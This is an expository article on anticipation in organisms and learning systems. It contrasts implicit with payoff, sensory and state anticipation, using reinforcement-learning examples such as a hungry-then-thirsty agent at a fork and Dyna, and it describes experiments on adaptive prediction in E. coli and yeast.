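# Implicit and explicit anticipation in organisms and learning systems

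## Anticipation, correlation and internal models

Organisms and machines often prepare for events before they happen, but they do so in very different ways. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* warms up when an animal swallows it and later, in the intestine, runs out of oxygen. Soon after it warms, while oxygen is still plentiful, the cell turns down the genes it uses to breathe oxygen and turns up those it uses to live without it. A person who hears a forecast of afternoon rain puts an umbrella in her bag on a dry morning. Both act now for a later benefit. But the person can say what she expects, can picture herself soaked, and would leave the umbrella at home if a friend offered to drive her back. The bacterium responds through a chemical pathway from heat to genes, and scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anything in such a pathway represents the coming lack of oxygen.

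### Anticipation and reaction

Anticipation is behaviour, or a change inside a system, that suits a later event and begins before the system has detected that event. A reaction begins after detection. The later event is the *outcome*. The *cue* is an event that the system detects now and that tends to come before the outcome. For the bacterium, the cue is warming and the outcome is the loss of oxygen, and for the person, they are the forecast and rain.

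*Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021), a review of anticipation in organisms without brains, distinguishes anticipation from reaction by timing. In reaction, a signal that rises and falls at the same time as some environmental condition controls the cell's response. The response always lags behind the condition, because the cell needs time to copy genes and to build and move proteins. In anticipation, the controlling signal regularly comes before the condition, which gives the cell time to prepare. Biologists had long considered *E. coli* reactive. On the conventional account, described in Princeton University's *Thinking ahead* (2008), the bacterium responds to conditions in the gut only after sensing the change.

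In one sense an anticipating system is still reacting, since it responds to a cue. Whether a response counts as anticipation therefore depends on what triggers it, when it starts, and which event it suits. A dog that salivates with meat in its mouth is reacting to food, but if it salivates in the same way at a bell that usually comes before dinner, it is anticipating food. Examining the saliva would not distinguish the two cases, which is one reason why, as Deans complains, physiologists routinely mistake anticipatory responses for reactive ones. Researchers long assumed that light or the pattern of sleep drove the daily cycles of human body temperature, growth hormone and the stress hormone cortisol, but closer measurement showed that the changes started before their supposed causes.

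Pursuit is less clear-cut because it could also be called a reaction. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) observed that a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, not to where it is. They thought an amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it. By the definition above, the cat's chase is anticipation, even though the cat can see the mouse the whole time. Its path suits the mouse's arrival at the meeting point, which the cat has not detected because it has yet to happen.

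Some researchers want a narrower definition. In *Anticipatory Behavior in Adaptive Learning Systems*, Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007) repeat their earlier definition of anticipatory behaviour as behaviour that depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs about the future as well as on the past and present. The umbrella example clearly meets this definition, but the bacterium meets it only if its pathway counts as a prediction, which is disputed. The same volume also uses the term "implicit" anticipation for systems that have no explicit knowledge of what will follow, and this term would cover the bacterium. An advantage of the wider definition is that it can be applied before settling what happens inside the organism or system.

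### How a cue carries information about an outcome

A cue is useful when the outcome is more likely, or less likely, after the cue than it is in general. The measure of this is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred:

P(outcome | cue) = P(cue and outcome) / P(cue)

The probability of an outcome given a cue is the share of the cue's appearances that are followed by the outcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a line of bacteria is observed over 1,000 periods. The surroundings warmed up in 100 of them, and oxygen soon ran out in 90 of those 100. Oxygen also ran out in 27 of the 900 periods without warming. The probability of oxygen loss is then 90/100, or 0.9, given warming and 27/900, or 0.03, without it. The overall probability is 117/1,000, or about 0.12. Warming is an informative cue because oxygen loss is much more likely after warming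 than it is overall. If oxygen ran out in 90% of periods regardless of temperature, its probability given warming would still be 0.9, but warming would be useless as a cue.

A cue can predict an outcome without causing it. A bacterium that enters an animal's gut meets warmth first and then low oxygen, though the warmth does not use up the oxygen. A system can benefit from such a link without any grasp of why it holds, but it then has no warning when the link fails, as it does when a microbiologist warms a flask of gut bacteria and keeps it well supplied with air.

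Preparing for an outcome is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability of the outcome given the cue, B is the benefit of being ready when the outcome comes, and L is the loss from preparing when it does not. If p is 0.9, the benefit need only be slightly more than one ninth of the loss. If p is 0.03, it must be more than 32 times the loss. Organisms face this trade-off constantly. *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals* (Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues, 2012) models how simple rules evolve for responding to signals of trouble that sometimes does not arrive. Deans argues that anticipation is most favourable where responses are slow and the environment is uncertain. This is compatible with the need for a dependable cue, because a cue is most useful where the outcome would be hard to guess without it.

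### Policy, value and transition model

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to improve its behaviour, also apply to animals. All three refer to a *state*, the situation a system is in at a given moment, and an *action*, something the system can do in that state.

A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy gives an action a = π(s) for each state s, while a stochastic policy gives π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Past rewards may have shaped the rule, but the rule itself contains no reward values and no description of later states.

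The *value* of a state is the reward that a system can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a single reward of 10 on the third step gives a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. A system can also store a value for each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a), and pick the action with the highest value. Each value combines future rewards into a single total, so nobody could work out from 8.1 alone what the reward is or what happens on the way to it.

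A *transition model* gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. This is the same kind of conditional probability as in the bacterial example, with the state and action together as the cue and the next state as the outcome.

An onlooker would see no difference between three commuters who all carry umbrellas on grey mornings, but they may choose to do so in different ways. The first does it from habit, without weighing anything; he has a policy. The second has learned over many such mornings to rate going without an umbrella at about 7 on a private scale of annoyance and carrying one at about 1, but she could not say where the 7 comes from. The third estimates that she has a 0.7 chance of getting wet without an umbrella, rates a soaking at 10, multiplies the two to get 7, and compares that with her rating of 1 for carrying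 the umbrella.

A transition model becomes a *runnable model* when the system can feed the model's output back in as input, and so step forward through time from its current state or from another state. Suppose that rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.6 and a dry day with probability 0.2. On a dry day, someone can still imagine a rainy day and work out the chance of rain two days after it: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic description of such a device in *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943). He defined a model as a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time, whether or not it looks like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor, made of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds oscillations of different frequencies into a curve that closely follows the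 height of the tide. Craik saw the same three steps in the machine and in thought: an outside process is translated into symbols or gear positions, these lead to others, and the results are translated back into events. An engineer can therefore test bridge designs without building them. A pathway from heat to genes, by contrast, runs only when heat arrives, and it produces a change in the cell's chemistry that it cannot use as input for another step.

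### Where the correlation comes from

A system can acquire a link between cue and outcome through selection over generations or learning within a lifetime. Selection doesn't require any individual to detect the link. A few bacteria in a population may carry a mutation that makes their genes for breathing oxygen respond to temperature. When warm surroundings then run out of oxygen, those cells lose less time adjusting and fewer of them die, so they leave more descendants. If this happens often enough, the mutation becomes common. This can happen quickly by evolutionary standards. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022) evolved anticipatory responses in the laboratory in about 850 generations.

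Learning changes a single individual, as when Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that had regularly come before food. Engineers train artificial neural networks in a similar way, adjusting the strengths of the connections in response to errors. Evolution resembles learning closely enough that Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, present evolved preparation in microbes as an analogue of Pavlovian conditioning. The two processes differ in speed and in who suffers from mistakes. A dog can be wrong about the bell many times and live, but a cell that dies when the oxygen runs out can't learn from the experience, so it has to inherit any link between an earlier signal and the loss of oxygen. Selection also acts on animals, and microbes could in principle learn. Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov (2021), in *A simple regulatory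 architecture allows learning the statistical structure*, show in a model of metabolism that a slight extension of a common regulatory circuit would let a single cell learn the statistics of its surroundings.

Neither selection nor learning gives access to the future. Selection favours a pathway because it suited past losses of oxygen, and learning adjusts a system to outcomes it has already met. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen started his theory from this limit. In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, Rosen (2012) wrote that, strictly speaking, an anticipatory system would be one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and that scientists had excluded such systems from study because they seemed to break the rule that causes precede effects. He argued that a system can contain a model that predicts the future and can act on the prediction, which exists now.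 Like the bacterium, the umbrella-carrier depends on the past, because forecasters make her forecast from past readings and regularities in earlier weather.

This dependence on the past shows when conditions change. Judith Rosen, in her preface to the second edition of Rosen's book, describes the garden plants sold near her home in western New York. Native plants there start to go dormant in mid to late August, in response to cues such as shortening days. Many of the "annuals" sold there are perennials from places without a hard winter, and they keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. Growers use the same fixed responses to make poinsettias flower for Christmas by imitating the right season indoors.

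### Early history

The modern discussion grew out of wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, was to use tracking data to extrapolate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Their 1943 paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth classified the behaviour of both animals and machines from the outside, by inputs and outputs. It also distinguished degrees of prediction. A cat chasing a mouse needs to predict only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target must also predict the stone's. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the notion of purpose but dropped the old idea of a cause that comes after its effect. In the same year, Craik proposed that an organism may carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible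 actions, on which it can try out alternatives. In a book written in the first half of 1979, Rosen used the internal model to define a class of systems, those that contain a predictive model of themselves or their surroundings and use its predictions to control what they do now.

### Two open questions

Rosen believed that much, if not most, of biological behaviour is based on models in this sense, down to the level of molecules. Others think this uses the word "model" too broadly. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, traces anticipation to the way a system's parts are organised, so he can account for it in animals that no one would credit with internal models of themselves. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, take up a distinction between anticipation that comes from internal simulation and anticipation that comes from lawful regularities in a system's ordinary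 functioning. This raises two questions. The first is whether a correlation that evolution or training has built into a system counts as a model, even if the system cannot run it. The second is whether acting on such a correlation counts as foresight or only as a well-timed reaction. The questions are separate, since one could accept that the bacterium has a model of the gut and still deny that it foresees anything.

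## The four kinds of anticipation: implicit, payoff, sensory and state

The bacterium that prepares for the gut and the person who packs an umbrella differ in what they store and in what they work out when they act. In 2003, Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard used differences like these to divide anticipation into four kinds. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues restate the scheme in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior* (2007). They contrast implicit anticipation with explicit anticipation, in which current behaviour depends on a representation of the future, and divide explicit anticipation into payoff, sensory and state anticipation.

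Butz (2005), in *Critical Comparison of Mechanisms based on Analogy, Proactive and Goal Directed Behavior*, uses "prediction" for the ability to predict future properties and "anticipation" for mechanisms that use predictions to improve learning or behaviour. For example, a heating system anticipates when it uses a weather station's temperature forecast to start early, whereas the weather station only predicts.

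### What each kind stores and computes

Implicit anticipation comes from a fixed reaction to present input. Butz and colleagues have in mind control programs that evolution or a designer has tuned so well that the system appears to take consequences into account. Such a system stores a policy and computes only the response that the policy assigns to its present state. In *The Role of Anticipation in the Emergence of Language*, Swarup and Gasser give the example of bacteria, whose anticipation they attribute to evolution. They add that such an agent does no learning of its own, because they treat learning as essentially equivalent to prediction. That condition looks too strict. A neural network can learn to steer a car by copying a human driver, and after training it may hold only a mapping from camera images to steering angles. If so, its behaviour doesn't depend on any representation of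 the future, even though it has learned.

A system with payoff anticipation stores an estimated reward for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The example that Butz and colleagues give is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without learning a transition model. If the reward arrives on the next step and nothing follows it, the agent corrects its estimate like this:

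new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. For actions with longer-term consequences, the agent also adds the discounted value of the state it has reached. Swarup and Gasser put honeybees in the payoff class because bees learn by association and probably don't plan with a predictive model. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for flying and ground predators. Swarup and Gasser think these calls need only payoff anticipation, though they expect the monkeys to be capable of more. These are judgements of plausibility, and Swarup and Gasser offer no experiment that would distinguish a payoff estimate from a predicted state.

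Sensory anticipation uses a predicted sensation to support perception. The system stores how its current sensations, often combined with the movement it is about to make, relate to what it will sense next. In work that Butz and colleagues summarise, Wolfram Schenck and Ralf Möller taught a camera head to predict how its image would change as it moved, and which parts of the image it could predict. Swarup and Gasser connect sensory anticipation with priming, in which one stimulus heightens attention to a later one, sometimes to the point of hallucination.

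A predicted sensation becomes useful when the system compares it with the sensation that arrives. Engineers often do this with the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement:

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case, and is larger when the prediction is less certain relative to the measurement. Suppose a robot expects a wall 10 metres ahead and its sensor reads 12. If the sensor is poor and K is 0.25, the robot puts the wall at 10.5 metres. A large gap between a reliable prediction and a measurement can also trigger a surprise response that speeds up the system's reaction. Animals may make the same comparison for their own movements. According to the reafference principle, a command to the muscles also generates an expectation of the sensations the movement will cause. Butz and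 Pezzulo, in *Anticipatory learning*, suggest that learning how one's own movements feel makes it possible to focus on other sensory information.

In state anticipation, a system uses a representation of a future state to choose or carry out an action. Usually the system stores a transition model and a way of rating states. To choose an action, it predicts the state each action would lead to and takes the action whose predicted state rates highest. Swarup and Gasser's example is a chimpanzee that comes across a termite nest and goes to find a stick.

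The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of alternatives. With two choices at each of ten forks, a system has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes to compare. Butz and colleagues describe a method called preventive state anticipation, in which the system predicts only what will happen if it carries on as usual, and changes course only if this leads somewhere bad. Ten forks then need ten predictions. Whether even this much prediction is worthwhile depends on the task. In an experiment by Birger Johansson and Christian Balkenius, which Butz and colleagues also summarise, two robots swapped places in arenas of different complexity. Without obstacles, the robots did best when they ignored each other, apart from a built-in reaction that avoided collisions. In more complex arenas, where it was hard to stay out of each other's way, they were fastest when each predicted the other's movements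 and resolved conflicts between their paths.

A system can also represent a future state as a goal. Butz, Herbort and Pezzulo, in *Anticipatory, Goal-Directed Behavior*, distinguish forward models, which predict the effect of an action in a situation, from inverse models, which select an action given the present situation and a goal. Inverse models follow the ideomotor principle, a nineteenth-century idea that people link actions to their usual effects, so that activating an effect as a goal calls up the action. Pezzulo (2007), in *the kinds and roles of anticipations; implicit and explicit anticipations*, holds that every goal-directed system is anticipatory, since a representation of the goal drives it and a mismatch between the goal and the present world activates it. He adds that not every anticipatory system is goal-directed, because a system can act on an expected event without pursuing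 a goal. A thermostat is reactive because it turns on the boiler only after it detects the cold, though a loose reading of his account of goals would include it, since its setting stands for a temperature that the room has not reached.

The explicit kinds can overlap because Butz and colleagues define payoff anticipation by what the system predicts but sensory anticipation by what the prediction is for. In a fast arm reach, for example, sensory signals arrive too slowly to keep the movement stable, so the brain has to rely partly on predicted feedback. Butz and colleagues treat this mainly as sensory anticipation, since the prediction stands in for a sensation. It also fits their definition of state anticipation, because a predicted state of the arm helps to carry out the action. A single system may also combine several kinds, and LIDA, a software architecture for autonomous agents, uses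 all three explicit ones.

### The same choice under each kind

A simple choice shows how the four kinds differ. An agent stands at a fork, with a room containing food on the right and a room containing water on the left. An experimenter trains the agent while it is hungry, when food is worth 10 and water 2. The experimenter then withholds water until the agent is thirsty, so that water is worth 10 and food 2, and returns the agent to the fork, where it has never been thirsty before. The numbers are invented, and discounting can be ignored because each room is one step away.

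An agent with implicit anticipation has stored the policy "at the fork, go right". It goes right whether or not it is thirsty, because thirst is not an input to the policy.

The payoff agent has stored 10 for right and 2 for left, so it also goes right. It gets food, now worth 2, and with α at 0.5 its estimate for right falls from 10 to 6, then to 4, 3 and 2.5 on later visits. That estimate keeps approaching 2 but never drops below it, while the estimate for left stays at 2 because the agent never goes there. An agent that always takes the higher number will therefore go right for as long as it stays thirsty. To discover its mistake, it must sometimes explore by trying an action with a lower estimate. If it goes left once after two trips to the right, the estimate for left rises from 2 to 6, which is higher than the 4 for right, and it goes left from then on.

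Sensory anticipation doesn't determine the agent's choice. An agent that turns right predicts the smell of food. If the experimenter has swapped the rooms, the agent smells damp stone instead, and the mismatch can direct its attention to the change. In the thirst test the rooms are not swapped, so the agent predicts the smell of food correctly, but this doesn't help it find water.

The state anticipator predicts that right leads to the food room and left to the water room. It rates the rooms by its present need, food at 2 and water at 10, and goes left on its first thirsty visit. This assumes that it can already rate water by thirst. A designer can build this in by making the value of water depend on a thirst signal, but it is less clear that an animal can do it before it has drunk the water while thirsty.

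| Kind | What the agent stores | Flow of information when it acts | First choice when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | A policy | Present state → action | Right |
| Payoff | An estimated reward for each action | Present state → estimated rewards → action with the highest | Right |
| Sensory | A link from present sensations and movements to the next sensations | Present sensation and movement → predicted sensation → comparison with actual sensation → attention or learning | None by itself |
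| State | A transition model and a way of rating states by present need | Present state and possible actions → predicted states → present worths → action with the highest | Left |

A thirsty agent can predict that going left leads to the water room and still go right. XACS, a rule-learning program that Butz, Herbort and Pezzulo describe, uses its rules to predict the outcome of each possible action, then picks the action whose outcome has the highest learned value. If XACS had learned those values while hungry, with no input for thirst, it would correctly predict the water room, look up a value of 2 for it, and go right. Gianluca Baldassarre's neural-network planner for a simulated robot avoids this problem by generating an internal reward whenever the robot achieves its current goal, so a new goal changes which predicted states are worth reaching.

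Going left does not prove that the agent predicted anything either. Suppose the experimenter had also trained the payoff agent at the fork on thirsty days, with thirst as part of its state. Its table would hold separate entries for the thirsty fork, 10 for left and 2 for right, and it would go left immediately. A policy with thirst as an input could do the same. The choice distinguishes the agents only when the combination of thirst and fork is new to them, which is why a revaluation test changes an outcome's value without allowing further practice. In *Anticipations Control Behavior*, Butz and Hoffmann (2002) simulated rat experiments of this general type with a program that learns the effects of its actions, and argued that model-free reinforcement learning could not explain the behaviour.

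### Why a stored payoff counts as explicit

The payoff agent's anticipation counts as explicit even though the agent stores nothing about rooms, food or water. Butz and colleagues require only that behaviour depend on a representation of the future, and the agent represents future reward. When the thirsty agent goes right and gets 2, its stored estimate of 10 is too high by 8, and the size of this error determines the correction. The policy "go right" may lead to a bad choice, but it contains no estimate to compare with the reward.

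The case for calling payoff anticipation explicit is much stronger while the agent is still learning than after its table stops changing. Once learning has stopped, adding 5 to both estimates would not change any choice, and an engineer could replace the table with the policy "go right" without changing the agent's behaviour. A sceptic could then say that the 10 only summarises past rewards, and there is little reason to call it a forecast rather than a mark of preference. While the agent is learning, however, its estimates are corrected against the rewards it receives. If someone added 5 to both during hungry training, the next rewards would be lower than the estimates, and with enough visits to both rooms the corrections would bring the estimates back towards 10 and 2.

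In actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) estimates future reward and another (the actor) holds the policy. The critic's estimates train the actor, but the actor usually does not use them when it chooses an action. If the critic is removed after training, the remaining agent anticipates implicitly, even though payoff estimates shaped its policy.

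### The successor representation

Between a table of payoffs and a model that can run lies the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state and action, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every other state later on, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, a, s′) = the average of n₁ + γn₂ + γ²n₃ + …

Here n₁ is 1 if the agent is in state s′ one step after taking action a in state s, and 0 if it is not. The term n₂ records the same for two steps later, and so on. The agent stores the worth of each state separately, as R(s′), and combines the two when it chooses:

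Q(s, a) = the sum over all states s′ of M(s, a, s′) × R(s′)

At the fork, M is 1 for the food room after going right and for the water room after going left, and 0 for the other two combinations. When thirst changes the worth of food to 2 and the worth of water to 10, the agent calculates 1 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 2 for right and 0 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 10 for left. It goes left at once, as the state anticipator does, after computing one weighted sum for each path.

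The table has weaknesses that a transition model avoids. Its expected visits depend on the policy the agent followed while learning them. Suppose that the right-hand path also has a side door to a large water tank, worth 20 to a thirsty agent, and that the agent, when hungry, always walked past the door on its way to the food. When it is later thirsty, its table gives 0 expected visits to the tank after going right, so it still rates right at 2 and goes left to the small supply. An agent whose transition model included where the door leads would consider going through it, count the 20, and go right. The table also goes out of date when the layout changes. If the agent learns that a new wall blocks the way to the water room, it has to relearn its expected visits, whereas a planner need only correct one transition.

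The successor representation is explicit by definition, because the agent uses the future states it expects to choose its actions. It is closer to state anticipation than to payoff anticipation, since it holds expectations about particular states and can combine them with new reward values. But it is not a model the agent can run, because the agent cannot feed an entry back in as a new state to work out the order of events.

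### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna, a family of reinforcement-learning programs dating from 1990, has a runnable model but uses it mainly for practice. While learning from real rewards, a Dyna agent also learns a model of transitions and rewards. It then takes imaginary actions in the model and updates its stored values from the imagined results, using the same rule as for real ones. Butz and colleagues call this offline simulation, because the simulated events need not relate to the agent's current situation. Online simulation, by contrast, starts from the current situation and informs the choice the agent is about to make.

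Suppose the thirsty agent is a Dyna agent and enters both rooms by a back door, without passing the fork. It finds that water is now worth 10 and food 2, and it updates the rewards in its model. Its stored estimates at the fork are still 10 for right and 2 for left, so if it were put there immediately, it would go right. If it first simulates one trip in each direction, with α at 0.5, both estimates become 6. After a second pair of simulated trips, they are 4 for right and 8 for left. The next time it reaches the fork, it goes left, although it has never made the trip while thirsty.

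On that visit the agent only compares two stored numbers. Butz, Herbort and Pezzulo therefore describe the way Dyna chooses its actions as effectively payoff anticipation, and its use of simulated events as a form of state anticipation. Dyna and a planner would make the same first move at the fork, and Butz and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell from behaviour alone whether earlier offline simulation or present planning is responsible. Varying the time between the back-door visit and the test would help here, since the planner would go left straight away and Dyna only after enough simulated practice. Dyna would also do worse if nobody let it in by the back door. It assumes that rewards belong permanently to states, so becoming thirsty would not by itself change its rating of the water room.

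Prediction can also shape a system during training. Butz's 2005 report describes a version of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a car, as "implicitly anticipatory". The network learned to match a human driver's recorded responses and to predict the next camera image. Predicting the image apparently made steering much easier to learn. To do it, the network had to tell situations apart, which left a fairly simple mapping from situation to steering. The word "implicitly" fits if the steering output made no use of what the network had learned about the next image. But both tasks shaped the same internal layers, so the steering may have depended on that information. Finding out would require examining the network itself, since a recording of the car's path would not be enough.

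### Other meanings of implicit and explicit

Other authors draw the line between implicit and explicit anticipation in different places, and some do not recognise implicit anticipation at all. *Cognitive Modeling*, a University of Tübingen background page for a workshop on anticipatory behaviour, requires an internal model that contains explicit results of actions. Neither the bacterium nor the payoff agent at the fork would meet this requirement. The payoff agent stores how much reward an action brings but not what the action leads to.

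In *Introducing Anticipation* (2019), the philosopher Roberto Poli calls anticipations explicit if the system is aware of them and implicit if they work below the threshold of awareness. A person who catches a ball while thinking about something else may well be relying on a prediction of where it will be. Her anticipation would then be explicit for Butz and colleagues but implicit for Poli. Butz and colleagues would also count the robot planners that look ahead as explicit anticipators, whether or not anything in them is aware.

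Poli also separates internal from external models. His example of an external model is a weather forecast that someone watches and acts on. This distinction is independent of the other two. For example, a roof window might close whenever a forecasting service sends it a rain signal. A detailed model of the atmosphere produced the signal, but the window has only a fixed reaction to it, so the window anticipates implicitly.

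Neuroscientists may use "explicit" to describe how neurons carry a signal. *Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (O'Reilly, Wyatte and Rohrlich, 2014) presents a model of learning in the cortex in which each cycle of about 100 milliseconds has two phases. In the expectation phase, deep layers of the cortex hold context from the previous cycle, and upper layers combine it with input from elsewhere in the cortex to form an expectation of what comes next. In the outcome phase, the actual event drives the network, which learns from the difference between the two patterns of activity. O'Reilly and colleagues note that individual neurons do not code this prediction error explicitly, because it exists only as a difference between successive states. The expectation itself is a pattern of activity about the next event, so it counts as explicit sensory anticipation in Butz and colleagues'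 sense if the network uses it to improve perception.

Psychologists also use the term implicit learning, which means picking up a regularity without being able to describe it. In a standard experiment, people press a key to match the position of a light, and they are not told that the positions follow a repeating sequence. Their responses speed up with practice and slow down when the experimenter changes the sequence, even in some people who cannot report that there was one. These people have learned to anticipate the next light, but their failure to report the sequence does not show how. They may have learned a fixed chain of responses, with each light or key press triggering the next movement, which would be implicit anticipation. Or they may be predicting the next position without being aware of it, which would be explicit anticipation.

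## Bacteria and yeast that prepare for what usually comes next

Biologists use the term adaptive prediction for a microbe's evolved ability to respond to a cue by preparing for the outcome that usually follows. Experimenters can test this kind of implicit anticipation by supplying the cue without the outcome, reversing their order, or letting a population evolve for hundreds of generations in conditions where the old order no longer holds. Biologists who thought of microbes as reactive already recognised one exception, the internal clocks that prepare some bacteria for sunrise, but such clocks can only anticipate events that recur regularly. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) pointed out that an event can look random on its own and still be predictable from another event. For example, an animal may swallow a bacterium at any hour,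 but the bacterium then warms up first and loses its oxygen supply afterwards.

### How a cue switches on genes for the outcome

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into RNA and building the protein from the copy. Proteins called regulators attach to the DNA beside a gene and speed up or slow down the copying. In the simplest arrangement, each condition has its own regulator. One sugar activates regulator 1, which switches on the genes for digesting that sugar, and a second sugar activates regulator 2, which switches on the genes for digesting the second. In adaptive prediction, regulator 1 also switches on the genes that regulator 2 controls. When the second sugar arrives, the cell already contains some of the proteins for digesting it, and regulator 2 then adds more.

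Mahilkar and colleagues write this arrangement as a balance for the amount of the protein that deals with the outcome:

rate of change = production due to the cue's regulator + production due to the outcome's regulator − loss through breakdown and dilution

Without the extra connection, the first term is zero. A mutation in the DNA beside the gene can make the term positive by letting regulator 1 attach there. Every term depends on current conditions in the cell, and none represents when the outcome will arrive.

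A connection between a cue and an anticipatory response may evolve more easily where one regulator already controls a large group of genes. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, suggest that a single new trigger for that regulator can then put the whole group under the cue's control.

### Networks that evolved in a computer

Tagkopoulos and colleagues first asked whether random mutation and selection could produce this kind of wiring. They simulated organisms with genes, RNA and proteins, and let mutations change reaction rates, duplicate or delete components, and connect one component to another. One protein harvested food but took a lot of energy to make, so an organism did best by making it only when food was present. Organisms that gathered enough energy copied themselves and replaced those with the least. In a typical run, signals in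 the environment appeared shortly before food.

The simulations covered nine environments, and well-adapted organisms evolved in all of them, though not in every run. In one of the hardest environments, food appeared soon after either of two signals alone but not after both together. No lasting solution emerged for more than a thousand rounds of the simulation, and a fairly good one later arose and disappeared. A gene then duplicated, the copy evolved separately, and descendants with the copy made the harvesting protein at the right times.

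The final network timed the delay correctly through chemistry alone. The first signal makes the cell produce a protein that acts as a timer. The timer switches on the gene for the harvesting protein but blocks the last chemical change this protein needs to work, so the harvesting protein builds up in an inactive form while the signal lasts. When the signal ends, the timer breaks down quickly and the harvesting protein becomes active just as the food arrives. The second signal has its own timer. If both signals come together, each helps convert the other's timer into an inactive form, so the gene stays off. A mutation that changes how fast a timer breaks down also changes the length of the delay. Of the network's 31 links, only 11 were essential to this behaviour.

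Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the regulatory networks of real microbes may largely embody a probabilistic model of their habitat. The simulation shows only that mutation and selection can link a cue to a response for a later event, in a world where the programmers had made the cue a reliable sign of that event.

### Warmth before low oxygen

To look for the same thing in a living microbe, Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew *E. coli* in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately. They measured gene activity across the genome while they warmed the cells from 25 to 37 °C with plenty of oxygen, and again while they cut off the oxygen. Warming turned down the genes for the TCA cycle, a set of reactions that feeds aerobic respiration, and for the enzyme that *E. coli* mainly uses for respiration when oxygen is plentiful. It turned up the genes for the enzyme that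 the cell mainly uses when oxygen is scarce. A cell that responds only to oxygen should not change its respiration genes when it warms up.

Across the genome, the changes after warming resembled the changes after oxygen loss, with a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two other disturbances served as controls. The correlation with oxygen loss was −0.06 for ultraviolet light and 0.11 for osmotic stress, which upsets a cell's water balance. The effects of warming and oxygen loss were therefore far from identical, but much more similar than a general reaction to disturbance would explain.

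Tagkopoulos and colleagues then let *E. coli* evolve with the order reversed. Oxygen rose (from 0 to 21%) 40 minutes after the temperature rose, and fell 40 minutes after the temperature fell. They varied the length of the periods at random so that cells could not benefit from following a fixed rhythm. Under this order, a cell with the natural response turns down its oxygen respiration just before oxygen arrives. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich periods increased by more than 50%, while growth in the cool, oxygen-free periods barely changed. The evolved strain's advantage over its parent was greatest immediately after oxygen rose. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the response to warming and the response to oxygen loss was 0.53 in the parent and 0.19 in the evolved strain. After 44 minutes, it was 0.39 in the parent and 0.06 in the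 evolved strain.

A short period of evolution removed most of the response, so it is not an unavoidable effect of heat on the cell's chemistry. However, the experiment measured the response's disadvantage in an environment where the usual pattern was reversed, not its benefit to a bacterium in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also allow that some other, unknown pattern in the wild might have produced the response.

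The link also works in reverse, since cutting off the oxygen switched on genes that protect the cell against heat, even though in the gut the warmth comes first. Tagkopoulos and colleagues took this as a sign that the cell also exploits the fact that the two conditions occur together. Brunke and Hube call joint responses to conditions that coincide "coordinate regulation" and reserve "adaptive prediction" for conditions that follow one another, though they admit that the two may be hard to tell apart. The response of *E. coli* to warmth could be some of each, because warmth comes before low oxygen as the bacterium enters the gut, and both conditions then persist for as long as it stays there.

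### Lactose before maltose

*E. coli* meets the sugar lactose in the upper part of the intestine and maltose in the lower part, about three hours later according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. Mitchell and colleagues supplied the bacterium with the two sugars in each order. Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) reports that lactose switched on the genes for digesting lactose and, partially, the genes for digesting maltose. Maltose did not switch on the lactose genes.

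The team found a similar pattern in wine yeast. As yeast ferments sugar, its surroundings heat up, alcohol accumulates and the acidity changes. Heat switched on genes that help the yeast withstand the next stage. In both species, early conditions switched on genes needed for later ones, but later conditions switched on only the genes needed at that stage. Mitchell and colleagues also found that microbes already exposed to the earlier condition did better when the later one arrived.

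The team tested what happens when maltose stops following lactose, using *E. coli* that another researcher, Erez Dekel, had grown for several months on lactose without maltose. These bacteria no longer switched on their maltose genes in response to lactose, but they still did so in response to maltose.

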